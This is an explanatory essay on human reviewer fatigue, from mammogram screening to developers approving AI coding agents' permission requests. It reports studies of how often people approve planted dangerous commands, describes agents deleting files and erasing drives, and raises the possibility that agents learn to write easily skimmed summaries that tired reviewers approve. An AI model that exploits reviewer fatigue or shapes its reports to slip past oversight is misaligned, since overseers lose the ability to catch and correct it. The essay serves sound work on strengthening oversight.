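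Many experts went straight from one batch to the next, so Taylor-Phillips and colleagues could use the same trial to study sessions of up to 200 cases without a break of 20 minutes or more. Over these sessions, the average time per case fell from 74 to 55 seconds and the recall rate fell from 4.66% to 3.24%. The number of cancers found did not change significantly. The researchers conclude that experts became stricter without losing sensitivity, and that they should be free to read up to 200 cases in a row.

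When two experts read a batch in opposite orders, both recalled fewer women as they went along. The first expert's early cases were the second's late ones, so a change in the cases cannot explain the falling recall rate. The studies of parole judges had no such comparison.

However, the finding that experts missed no more cancers is uncertain. The estimated odds of detecting a cancer fell by 0.2% for every five women, or about 8% over 200, with a 95% interval from a fall of about 21% to a rise of about 3%. A loss of 8% is roughly what the formulas for d′ would predict. If a fresh expert catches 80% of cancers, becoming strict enough to explain the drop in recalls would reduce this to about 74%. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that the real loss was smaller because fresh experts recall women with only the faintest signs of cancer, so a slightly stricter expert would miss few additional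 cancers. The data are consistent with both the predicted loss and a smaller one.

*Does it matter for the radiologists' performance* (Backmann, Larsen and colleagues, 2021), a study of 2.9 million readings by 148 radiologists in Norway, did find a loss. Between the 10th and the 150th case in a session, the share of cancers caught fell from 88.6% to 85.9%, while false alarms fell from 5.2% to 4.1%. Doctors call the share caught "sensitivity," but sensitivity in the sense used here hardly changed. Calculated from these rates, d′ was 2.83 at the 10th case and 2.82 at the 150th, while the threshold rose from 0.21 to 0.33. The Norwegian radiologists, like the English experts, seem to have become stricter, but in Norway the drop in cancers caught was visible.

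The radiologists also sped up, from a median of 35 seconds per case to 23. Backmann and colleagues estimate that this accounted for 17% of the fall in cancers caught. Staff seem to have brought some suspicious cases to the radiologists' attention first, so the order was not entirely random, and the researchers left out the first three cases in each session. They counted a cancer as missed only if the other radiologist had flagged it, so the figures exclude cancers that both overlooked.

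In England, experts recalled more women again after a pause of 20 minutes or more, and more still after a night away. They had become more willing to recall women but no better at telling cancer from healthy tissue, which should have improved if rest had refilled a store of judgment. More breaks might help a clinic that wanted to catch more doubtful cases, but it would have to accept more false alarms.

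Other studies of radiologists suggest the opposite. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a 2020 study by Alshabibi and colleagues as evidence that experts' reliability changes over time. In the 2020 study, 197 radiologists read sets of test mammograms at workshops. They correctly cleared 82.7% of normal cases in the early morning but only 71.7% in the late morning. The rate returned to 81% in the middle of the afternoon and dropped again to 74% toward evening.

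A store of judgment that lunch refilled would produce this pattern. But the share of cancers the radiologists found did not change significantly, and the study compared times of day, not the number of cases each radiologist had already read. Different radiologists may also have read at different hours. A third of the test cases were cancers and no patient was at risk, so the radiologists had different expectations and less at stake than in a clinic. The English and Norwegian studies are better evidence about ordinary screening, though they don't explain why false alarms rose at the workshops.

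Experience may also matter. RSNA's *Radiologist Fatigue, Experience Affect Breast Imaging Call Backs* describes a study of clinics in Rhode Island, where radiologists with five years of experience or less recalled more women as the day went on. When they used three-dimensional mammograms, the odds of a recall rose by 11.5% with every hour, which would nearly double them over six hours. Less experienced radiologists may become more cautious when tired, or less able to tell harmless shadows from cancer, but we can't tell which from the recall rate alone. The experts in the English trial had to read mammograms from at least 5,000 women a year, so their steadiness over 200 cases may not extend to people new to the work.

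## What happens when people approve AI actions one after another

Much like radiologists who screen for cancer, software developers who supervise AI agents decide many cases quickly, and hardly any of the cases matter. Unlike radiologists, developers are often in the middle of other work when a request appears. Companies that make agents worry about approval fatigue, in which people stop reading requests closely after approving many of them. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the AI companies Anthropic and Perplexity both consider it a core weakness of asking people for confirmation, and researchers at Google DeepMind expect attackers to cause it deliberately. The term implies that fatigue is the cause, but people may stop reading requests closely for other reasons, and some may never have read them closely.

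### How an agent asks permission

A coding agent is a language model that can act on a computer as well as write text. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) describe how it works in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. The model proposes an action, such as editing a file or running a command. A program called the harness compares the action with a set of rules, then carries it out, blocks it or pauses to ask the user. When asked, the user sees the command and approves or refuses it, and can often tell the harness not to ask about similar commands again. The harness passes the result back to the model, which proposes its next action. A session can have hundreds of these rounds.

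Users differ in how much of this they set up themselves. In interviews for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), one developer described keeping a list of things the agent must never delete, while others used the default settings.

A request can be hard to judge even for someone who reads it. In one case that Zhong and colleagues describe, a user asked OpenAI's agent Codex to replace one word in a file. The harness then prompted the user to approve a dense one-line script that checked for the file, made the replacement and searched the result. A request to run a file called setup.py is much shorter, but it doesn't show what the file will do. A developer learns little more by studying such a request for longer, so she has to open the file to judge the request properly.

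### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest experiment on permission requests. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers, who worked in an environment set up for the study rather than on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what the researchers were measuring. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

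Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, blocked the command. About 17% blocked it when it came early in a session, and about 5% did when it came after 50 or more requests.

The drop is steep, but even the early testers mostly approved the dangerous command. If all the testers had done as well as the early ones, about 179 of them would have blocked it instead of 143. The decline over the session therefore accounts for roughly 36 of the 910 misses, or 4%. Without the decline, people would still approve 83% of dangerous commands.

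Anthropic also reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. The 97% figure is weak evidence of carelessness. If one request in a thousand is dangerous, a developer who reads every request and never makes a mistake will approve 99.9% of them. The experiment is more informative because the right answer was known.

Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making automated approval the default for most individual and team users. An automated check blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. Anthropic had commercial reasons to favor automated approval, since agents that don't stop to ask can work for longer. It reports that teams using automated approval complete about 25% more code changes. Anthropic also chose the comparison, though that doesn't make the 13.6% wrong. In an earlier article, *How we built Claude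 Code auto mode*, it acknowledged that the check had missed 17% of 52 risky actions from real sessions and was no substitute for careful human review of critical systems. The testers were a benchmark for typical reviewing, and a careful reviewer might do far better.

Anthropic did not report how often testers blocked harmless requests, so the experiment can't show whether they became worse at recognizing danger. Suppose early testers blocked 3% of harmless requests, the share that users reject in practice. If late testers still blocked 3%, their sensitivity (d′) fell from about 0.9 to 0.2. If late testers blocked 0.5%, their sensitivity did not change, and they only needed more evidence before blocking a request.

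### What could explain the figures

At least five explanations are possible, and they account for different parts of the results.

| Explanation | Most testers approved the command even early on | Blocking fell from 17% to 5% | Users reject plans far more often than commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| A drained store | No | Yes | No |
| Effort cost | Yes, if checking rarely seems worthwhile | Yes, if the cost rises | Yes, if reading a plan pays off more |
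| An expectation that requests are harmless | Yes, if people bring it with them | Yes | Yes |
| Low stakes in the test | Yes | Not without a further assumption | No, because those figures come from real use |
| Differences between people | No | Yes | No |

If approving requests drains a store of judgment, testers should have done well at the beginning, when the store was full. It is also unclear why 50 approvals would drain it when the Swedish nurses changed so little after about 26 medical calls. Testers who barely read the requests were hardly making decisions. The coding they did between requests may have tired them, but in that case the number of requests partly measures how long they had worked.

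*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a human reviewer has a limited store of attention, and that routine requests use up what the reviewer needs for the dangerous one. It compares a program that refers five actions a day to a reviewer with one that refers five hundred. On this view, reviewers should make better decisions when they get fewer requests.

An experiment in Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, gives some reason to doubt that people judge more carefully when they get fewer approval requests. People without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group of 34 people decided on every action. Another group of 35 first set a rule for each of four kinds of action (allow, ask or never),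 which cut the number of requests to about 11. When the assistant asked about an action that went too far, the group with fewer requests approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% in the other group. The comparison is imperfect because the rule-setters saw only the actions they had chosen to decide case by case, and 18 requests are too few to exhaust anyone.

A developer who opens a script to check a command will almost always find that the command is safe. As in the model of rational inattention, it can then be sensible to stop looking, even if each check takes only modest effort. This would explain why so many testers failed from the start. Reading a plan is more worthwhile because it can prevent an hour of wasted work. But users may also reject a plan because they have changed their minds or want something added, so the 39% doesn't measure how well they spot danger.

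*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers, gives better evidence that people direct their effort selectively. About half said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote. Of these careful reviewers, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People who can work through hundreds of lines of code are still able to read a command. Developers who compared the old and new versions of the code line by line were more careful about some risky actions, perhaps because they were used to looking for specific changes.

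None of this shows that the same effort becomes *more* burdensome during a session. Offering people a large reward for catching a dangerous command after 50 requests would help to test that, just as a large reward would after a long laboratory task.

**Testers may have come to expect harmless requests.** As they learned how rare dangerous commands were, they may have needed stronger evidence to judge a command dangerous, as watchers seem to do with rare signals. Suppose a tester starts out believing that one request in 20 is dangerous, as firmly as if she had already seen 20 requests and one was dangerous. After 50 more requests, all harmless, she should put the chance at one in 70. If her sensitivity is 2 and she sets her threshold to be right as often as possible, she will catch 32% of dangerous commands at the start and 13% after the 50 requests. A tester who had used coding agents for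 months would start with an estimate much lower than one in 20, so she would miss most dangerous commands from the beginning.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) found signs of this kind of learning in a controlled experiment. Thirty-six people each used a coding agent for six short programming tasks. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and in two it had a defect that the checks did not catch. Participants fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 cases. They fixed 12 of 24 when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came between the visible failure and the hidden defect. A single success may have restored their trust in the agent, though the 1 of 11 result comes from just six people.

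Participants also improved over the session. They found 28% of hidden defects in the first three tasks and 51% in the last three, after seeing their results from the first three. Practice probably helped too, and it could have hidden some tiredness. But a depleted supply of judgment doesn't explain why people did better after feedback and just after a failure. Expectations that change with experience explain both, and they fit more of Anthropic's figures than the other explanations do.

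Low stakes may explain much of the 83% failure rate early in sessions, since the testers had none of their own files to lose. A participant in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues said the tasks "felt low stakes" and that they would have checked more if the work had been serious. Low stakes don't explain the decline, unless testers took a while to realize that nothing could go wrong.

They probably don't fully explain the early failures either. Yan's participants had nothing at stake, yet those who decided on every action blocked about 60% of the ones that went too far. Their task was easier in other ways, since they had no other work to do, they read plain-language descriptions, and more than a third of the actions they saw were unrequested.

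People also skip reviews when their own work is at risk. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions begin with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users have used that setting or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers of safety-critical systems reported approving most kinds of action without close review more often than other developers did. There is no sign that higher stakes made them more careful, though they may use agents for different work.

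Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with automated approval. This suggests that people also review poorly outside test environments. But users chose their own settings and may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work, so the comparison can't show how much harm poor reviewing caused.

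Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Anthropic did not say whether it chose the command's position at random. Testers who approve every request immediately will get through more requests than those who read them, so they may be more likely to be in the late group.

Suppose, for illustration, that careful testers block 40% of dangerous commands and hasty ones block 2%, however long they have been working. If 40% of the early group and 8% of the late group are careful, the early group will block about 17% and the late group about 5%. The whole decline would then come from who was in each group. Such a large difference between the groups may be unlikely, but a smaller one could still produce part of the drop. Developers do vary in how they supervise agents. Wu and colleagues found that differences between developers explained 28%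 of the variation in how much independence they gave an agent, while differences between kinds of task explained 2%.

Researchers could rule this out by randomly making the dangerous command either the fifth or the sixtieth request, and making sure everyone reaches the sixtieth. Newer experiments are too short to help. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), 80 volunteers used one of four approval screens, but each made only 12 decisions.

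### What people report about their own reviewing

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing files, to look for failures outside the laboratory. In 158, someone had suffered harm, such as an erased drive. The others described attacks that researchers had demonstrated or flaws that had not yet hurt anyone.

User review contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the request did not make clear what the command would do; a few involved both. Users looked at a command and approved it only in the cases with unclear requests, where a fresh reviewer might have done no better.

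Zhong and colleagues attribute the automatic approvals to decision fatigue, because users would otherwise have to answer hundreds of requests per session. But a person can decide to switch requests off first thing in the morning, before getting tired. One user turned off a protection against deleting files so that the agent could clear out duplicates, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. That user wanted a job done without interruptions and may not have been tired. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*. They warn designers against the opposite mistake, which is to assume that someone who keeps approving an action wants the agent to have permanent permission, when the approvals may reflect fatigue.

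Public reports also can't show how often reviewing fails. People post about disasters, but rarely about a dangerous command they refused, and they can't post about harm they never noticed.

Boston Consulting Group and the University of California, Riverside, surveyed 1,488 full-time workers in the United States and asked them directly about tiredness. *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (Axios, 2026) reports that 14% of those who used AI said they had at some point experienced mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond their cognitive capacity. The researchers call this "AI brain fry." *‘AI brain fry’ is real* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that workers whose use of AI required a lot of oversight put in 14% more mental effort than others, and had 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload. Among workers with brain fry, 34% intended to leave their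 jobs, compared with 25% of the rest.

This is reasonable evidence that people who do more AI oversight feel more tired, and employers have reason to care about that even if those people's decisions are as good as ever. It doesn't show that the oversight made them tired. Demanding jobs may involve more oversight and more fatigue for separate reasons, and people answering the question about brain fry had to identify the cause of their own tiredness, which they may not know.

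Self-reports are an even weaker guide to the quality of decisions. When participants in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues missed a hidden defect, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. They had nearly always done more checking than the experiment required, but often this meant rerunning the example they had been given or asking the agent to check its own work. Yan's participants felt in control under every arrangement, including the one that let the most unrequested actions through. In the six-hour experiment by Wiehler and colleagues, people's choices changed in a way that their reported tiredness did not reveal.

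The survey's explanation of brain fry seems to describe a limit on how fast people can process information, rather than a supply that runs out. According to a passage quoted in ITPro's *Concerns are mounting over the cognitive impact of AI*, workers must pay attention to "more outcomes for more tools in the same amount of time." Julie Bedard, a co-author of the survey, told Fortune that things were moving too fast for people to process. If that is the problem, supervising fewer agents at once should help more than stopping an hour earlier. Supervision can also be tiring when there is less work overall. Half of the developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues said both that agents had lightened their workload and that at least five of ten supervision activities were very or extremely demanding.

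### Whether oversight degrades the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising agents does more lasting damage, because "oversight degrades the overseer." An agent produces plans, commands and results faster than anyone can examine them, so its user starts approving them out of habit. Because the agent does the work, the user also loses track of what is happening and gets less practice. This makes her less able to notice the agent's next mistake, which makes her more dependent on it. The argument extends an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails.

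Mitchell and colleagues add that the damage could spread to the agents. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train on them, agents may learn to write confident, easily skimmed summaries, since tired users approve those most readily. The risk is plausible, but they present it only as a possibility and have no experiment that demonstrates it.

Mitchell and colleagues' argument combines tiredness, which develops within a day, with loss of skill, which takes months. A tired developer reviews worse on Monday afternoon than on Monday morning and has recovered by Tuesday, while one who has lost skill reviews worse than she did a year ago even when she is well rested. They recommend breaks and rotation between tasks for tiredness, and regular work without AI to preserve skill, but neither remedy would do much for the other problem.

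Losing a skill is also nearly the reverse of using up a store, which shrinks with use. If Aristotle was right that experience builds judgment, a developer who approves everything without thinking loses judgment because she exercises it too little. Limiting her to 50 approvals a day wouldn't help unless she spent the time she saved on work that required her to think.

Skill probably matters for oversight. In an experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and beginners 17%, though each group had only six or seven people. There is much less evidence that oversight erodes skill. One person they interviewed thought her coding was getting rusty because she used AI for everything. But people in the experiment who had used agents more did not do measurably better or worse than the others. Mitchell and colleagues cite research linking AI use to weaker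 critical thinking, and a study that found less connectivity in the brains of people who wrote essays with a language model. Most of this work concerns people who hand their own tasks to AI. It doesn't track how well overseers catch errors after months on the job.

Experience may also change how people supervise without making them worse at it. Wu and colleagues cite records from millions of Claude Code sessions, in which experienced users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. These users may have stopped checking every step and started watching for signs of trouble, which could be a better use of their attention.

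Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorize, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. Both points suggest that adapting will be harder, but they don't show that it will fail.

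As one remedy, Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors in an agent's work to see whether the overseer catches them. This would also provide the missing evidence. An employer could plant errors at random times of day for a year with developers who mainly approve an agent's work, and randomly choose some of them to also write code without AI every week. If both groups caught fewer errors in the afternoon but did as well in December as in January, the problem would be tiredness. If the developers without the weekly coding caught fewer errors each month, even in the morning, they would be losing skill.

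## How to divide decisions between AI systems and human reviewers

Employers can let software settle the easy cases and send the rest to a human reviewer, who then has fewer decisions to make. If judgment gets worse with use, this should make her more accurate on the cases she still sees. If it doesn't, the employer gives up her check on the cases the software settles and may get little in return.

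### Learning to defer

Researchers call this arrangement learning to defer. One part of the system, the classifier, answers each case and estimates the chance that its answer is right. Another part, the gate, either accepts that answer or passes the case to a person. Training penalizes every wrong final answer, whoever gave it. As Mou and colleagues show, the fewest errors result from sending a case to a person if

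chance that the person is right ≥ chance that the classifier's best answer is right

Suppose a classifier is 80% sure that an insurance claim is honest. The claim should go to a reviewer who gets 90% of such claims right, but not to one who gets 70% right. This rule treats wrongly approving a claim as no worse than wrongly rejecting one, and it ignores the cost of the reviewer's time, so an employer may have good reasons not to follow it.

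Most earlier systems treated a person's accuracy as constant. If a reviewer's accuracy falls from 90% to 70% over a day, a claim on which the classifier's confidence is between those two figures should go to her in the morning and stay with the classifier in the afternoon. A decline changes the division of work only if her accuracy falls below the classifier's confidence, so a reviewer who slips from 99% to 92% should still get the same claim.

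### A reviewer who tires on a fixed curve

Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, built a system around a formula for fatigue. If n is the number of cases a person has already decided in a session, her accuracy is

w₀ + (w_peak − w₀) · (n/n_peak)² while she warms up, until n reaches n_peak

w_base + (w_peak − w_base) / (1 + exp(k · (n − n_mid))) after that

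She starts at w₀, improves to w_peak and then declines toward w_base. The decline is steepest at n_mid, and k sets how sudden it is. In the first of three example curves, she starts at 90%, peaks at 100% and ends at 70%, with k at 0.1. The peak comes 5% of the way through the session, and the decline is steepest at 37.5%. For a session of 200 cases, these values give the following figures.

| Cases already decided | 0 | 10 | 50 | 75 | 100 | 150 |
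|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 100% | 98% | 85% | 72% | 70% |

The count n rises by one only when the gate sends her a case. Sending her a case now therefore makes her less accurate on later ones, so the gate has to reserve her for cases where she can help most. Zhang and colleagues trained the gate by reinforcement learning, in which software makes choices in a simulation and learns to favor those that score well. The gate earned a point for every right answer from either the person or the classifier. It received a growing penalty if the share of cases going to the person left a chosen range, such as 55% to 65%.

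They compared the method with four existing methods that assume constant accuracy, using four sets of images that included slides of colon tissue and photographs in 100 categories. The score was average accuracy over every possible split of the work, from all human to all AI. On the photographs, the new method scored 74.0 and the best existing method scored 71.0. On the other three sets, the new method led by 0.9 to 1.5 points.

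The new method's lead depended on how fast the simulated person tired. When each method had trained on the fatigue pattern it was tested on, the new method led by 0.8 points for a person who hardly tired, 3.8 for one who tired at a normal rate and 5.0 for one who tired rapidly.

All of these people were simulated. Zhang and colleagues took the general shape of the curve from psychological research but chose the numbers themselves, so the curve is an assumption, not a measurement. In the main test with photographs, simulated accuracy fell toward a floor of between 40% and 50%. The researchers also tested their method with the decline found in a 1997 study of mammogram reading, in which the share of cases that radiologists correctly recalled fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings, and it again did best. This shows that the method would help if reviewers declined that much, but the much larger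 studies of screening in England and Norway found smaller changes or none.

The curve also assumes that reviewers get worse at telling honest claims from fraudulent ones. Their sensitivity (d′) falls from about 4.1 when they get 98% of both kinds right to about 1.0 when they get 70% right. But the Norwegian radiologists seem only to have become stricter, which an employer could correct without taking cases away from them.

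### Following a reviewer's recent accuracy

Mou and colleagues' gate learns from examples how a person's accuracy on the next case relates to their position in the session and their record of right and wrong recent decisions, rather than assuming a curve. In principle, it can track someone who tires, recovers after lunch or gets better with practice.

For realistic patterns, Mou and colleagues looked at 2,571 online workers who had each sorted 200 small pictures into ten categories, such as cats and trucks. The workers were right 94.9% of the time on average. For 18 of them, or 0.7%, accuracy dropped by more than ten percentage points from the first 100 pictures to the second 100. Nine of the 18 had passed the checks meant to catch inattentive workers. Other workers stayed accurate on the same pictures, so the pictures did not cause the drop.

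The researchers present this as evidence that people's reliability drifts even in a simple task. It is at least as good evidence that large declines are rare, though judging 200 easy pictures takes much less thought than judging 200 insurance claims. Not all of the declines looked like a limited supply being gradually used up. One worker's accuracy was nearly perfect for about 120 pictures and then collapsed. Another worker's accuracy fell to about 15% around the 100th picture and soon returned to its original level, which looks more like a lapse of attention.

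Mou and colleagues built simulated reviewers from three of the 18 workers. With these reviewers, their method made the combined system 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points more accurate than a method that ignored time. The gains were similar when they replayed the workers' real answers, although the smallest could have been due to chance.

The record of recent decisions contributed little to these gains. Withholding it reduced them by at most 0.36 points, because the simulated reviewers followed the same pattern in training and in the test, so their position in the session already provided most of the information the gate needed. The record helped more when a reviewer departed from the expected pattern, adding as much as 0.58 points during an unexpected 15-point drop in accuracy. The two methods are therefore more similar than they seem, since both rely mostly on knowing in advance how a person's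 performance will decline.

A test with chest X-rays gives more reason to doubt that either is needed. Mou and colleagues simulated a radiologist whose accuracy varied over the week in the same pattern as the quality of trainee radiologists' draft reports. When they kept the simulated accuracy within the range of real radiologists, about 70% to 89%, the variation was too small to change which images should go to the radiologist, so they had to exaggerate it to compare the methods.

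The record is also hard to get, because an employer learns whether a reviewer was right only if someone checks later, and only for cases she saw. If the gate stops sending her cases because she seems tired, there will be no new decisions to show that she has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest still sending her an occasional case. They also warn that employers could use such records to monitor individual workers, and want their use restricted to dividing up the work.

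### Reading 200 claims or 50

The best way to divide the work depends heavily on how much the reviewer's judgment declines. Suppose 200 claims arrive in a day and 20 of them, randomly placed, are fraudulent. Our claims reviewer could read all 200, or a filter could pass her 50 claims that include 18 of the frauds and approve the other 150, including two frauds that nobody will catch.

On the first curve from Zhang and colleagues, her accuracy averages about 81% over 200 claims and 98% over the first 50. She catches 0.81 × 20 ≈ 16.2 frauds if she reads the full list and 0.98 × 18 ≈ 17.7 if she reads the short one. If her accuracy stays at 95%, she catches 19 from the full list and only 17.1 from the short one. The table adds two other possibilities.

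| How her accuracy changes | Frauds caught from all 200 | Frauds caught from the filtered 50 |
|---|---|---|
| First curve from Zhang and colleagues | 16.2 | 17.7 |
| No change, always 95% | 19.0 | 17.1 |
| Same decline as the Norwegian radiologists | 17.4 | 15.9 |
| First curve, with full recovery after every 50 claims | 19.6 | 17.7 |

The short list is better if

share of frauds the filter passes × her accuracy on the short list > her accuracy on the full list

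On the first curve, a filter that passes her 17 of the 20 frauds is good enough. If her accuracy never changes, even a filter that passes her all 20 can do no better than having her read everything. The decline among the Norwegian radiologists is too small to justify a filter that misses two frauds.

The last row of the table concerns recovery, which Zhang and colleagues assume happens overnight but not during a session. If a break restored the reviewer completely, or if four reviewers took 50 claims each, reading every claim would catch more frauds than the filter does, even with a steep decline. An employer who believes the decline is steep should therefore compare the filter with breaks and extra staff, as well as with one exhausted reviewer.

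A filter also has advantages that don't depend on tiredness. It saves the reviewer three-quarters of her reading. It reduces false alarms because she sees 32 honest claims instead of 180, so if she is always 95% accurate, she wrongly flags about two instead of nine. It also raises the share of frauds among the claims she sees from 10% to 36%. If her sensitivity is 2 and she sets her threshold to be right as often as possible, she catches 76% of the frauds in the short list, compared with 46% in the full list. That is 13.7 frauds with the filter and 9.2 without it.

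This last advantage could disappear if the filter removes the obviously honest claims and leaves her with those that look most like fraud. If her sensitivity on the short list is only 1, she catches 8.5 frauds, slightly fewer than if she had read everything. The remaining claims may also be more tiring. Zhang and colleagues count every case as equally tiring and acknowledge that this is unrealistic. If each of the 50 claims tires her twice as much as an ordinary one, the short list gives her little advantage on the first curve, with 16.5 frauds caught compared with 15.8 from the full list.

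### Breaks, better questions, more time and planted errors

Filters are only one way to help a reviewer, and the explanations for poor decisions recommend different things.

If making decisions uses up a limited resource, or hard thinking causes a physical state that rest reverses, employers should cap the number of cases each reviewer handles and schedule breaks. At airports in the European Union, baggage screeners must already take a break or switch tasks after 20 minutes of looking at X-ray images, according to *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (2023). Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020) point out in *Why stop after 20 minutes?* that this limit is a precaution without clear evidence behind it. They had professional screeners examine simulated images for an hour, with one group taking a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes and the other working without breaks.

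Neither group's performance declined over the hour, and breaks made no difference to it. Screeners who took breaks did report less distress, a difference that Sterchi (2023) describes as small but statistically significant in *Should security officers be limited to 20 minutes of X-ray image screening?*. The experiment tested breaks, not rotation between tasks, but if performance holds up for an hour without either, there is little decline for rotation to prevent. The result could be different in a longer or busier session.

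Evidence from other jobs doesn't give a clear maximum either. *Rostering in Air Traffic Control*, a review of controllers' schedules, finds that research on how long people can work without a break appears contradictory, possibly because the jobs differ so much. The evidence for protecting sleep, including the trial of interns' hours, is much better. Comfort is a good enough reason to give reviewers breaks, but employers shouldn't assume that a break every 20 minutes will help reviewers catch more errors.

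If effort seems less worthwhile to reviewers over time, they need fewer and more important questions, along with feedback on their answers. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) describes several attempts to choose which questions AI agents should ask people. Singapore's government framework suggests requiring approval for actions that are high-stakes, irreversible or unusual, or that cross a boundary the user has set. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites, asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some risky tasks.

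Mitchell and colleagues suggest further ways to make a reviewer think before she approves an action, such as writing down her own view before seeing the agent's recommendation or answering a question about what her approval assumes. They recommend that employers drop targets for the volume of work approved and avoid choosing reviewers who benefit when an action goes ahead. These changes would give her more reason to review carefully. They concede that people may dislike systems that discourage overreliance.

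The evidence for this approach is indirect. Feedback nearly stopped the decline in the nine-minute experiment by Robison and colleagues, while rewards in the experiment by Mlynski and colleagues raised effort but not performance. Reducing the number of requests may not help by itself, since people in Yan's experiment who received fewer requests approved a larger share of the actions that went too far. Feedback is also scarce in ordinary approval work, because a developer who carelessly approves a harmless command sees the same result as one who checked it.

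If the problem is how many decisions a reviewer can check in an hour, the solution is more reviewers or slower systems. Suppose three coding agents each send a developer 12 requests an hour, and a proper check takes two and a half minutes. She would need to do 90 minutes of checking every hour. She could supervise two agents if she did nothing else, or her employer could find someone to share the work. Grouping related actions into one request may help, but only if she can judge them together faster than one by one. The small study of airport screeners working at different speeds gives some support for slowing the work down.

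Breast screening experts can also take longer over a difficult image. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest this as one reason the experts' performance holds up better than that of people watching radar. A harness that paused an agent until the developer answered would give her similar freedom, as long as nobody penalized her for the delay.

When errors are rare, an employer can plant some for reviewers to find. Airports use threat image projection, in which the X-ray machine adds a picture of a weapon or bomb to the image of a real bag. Planted cases make targets more common, give reviewers feedback, and let the employer measure how many they miss.

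Planting fake frauds among the claims can help a lot if reviewers treat them as real. Suppose a batch of 1,000 claims includes 10 frauds, and the employer adds 100 fake frauds. This raises the share of fraudulent claims from about 1% to 10%. A reviewer with a sensitivity of 2 who sets her threshold to be right as often as possible will then catch 46% of frauds instead of 10%, which means four or five of the real ones instead of one. But she also reads 10% more claims and wrongly flags about 18 honest ones per batch, up from about one in every two batches.

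This calculation fits the experiments by Wolfe and colleagues, in which bursts of frequent targets with feedback made people more willing to report targets but also increased false alarms. Such bursts don't make anyone better at telling good cases from bad, but an employer may still want reviewers to be more willing to raise the alarm when the target is a dangerous command or a bomb.

Planted cases have to look real. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, 51 professional screeners looked for visual flaws and implausible situations in 600 X-ray images with planted threats from a European airport. Screeners there had caught 88% of the planted threats. They may be very good at the job, or some of the threats may have been easy to recognize as fakes, in which case the figure would overstate how many real weapons they find. Individual scores are also imprecise.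 A screener who catches 88% of threats on average will often score anywhere between about 79% and 97% on 50 planted images, so when a manager compares two screeners after a month, the difference between their scores may be due to chance.

With AI agents, the employer must also make sure that a command planted as a test can't run, as Anthropic did in its study of permission requests. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a reviewer who misses a test could be given a break, a different task or more training. They warn that the tests are a form of workplace surveillance, and that reviewers may learn to do well on them without reviewing any better.

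### What European law requires of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems while the systems are in use. Under the current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the overseer must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for signs of malfunction, interpret the output correctly, ignore or reverse it, and stop the system. She must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces. For remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces at a distance, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

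None of this applies yet. Lawmakers amended the Act in 2026, partly because technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) briefing, updated in October 2026, the rules for high-risk systems used for purposes the Act lists will now apply from 2 December 2027. The rules for high-risk AI built into products that other European laws already regulate will apply from 2 August 2028.

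Article 14 doesn't mention workload, tiredness, or how long an overseer should have for each case. *Article 26*, on the European Commission's website, requires organizations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with competence, training and authority, and to give them "the necessary support." It sets no limit on cases or hours, and leaves organizations free to arrange their own resources. A regulator could still argue that nobody can oversee a system effectively in twenty seconds per decision, or that necessary support includes enough time.

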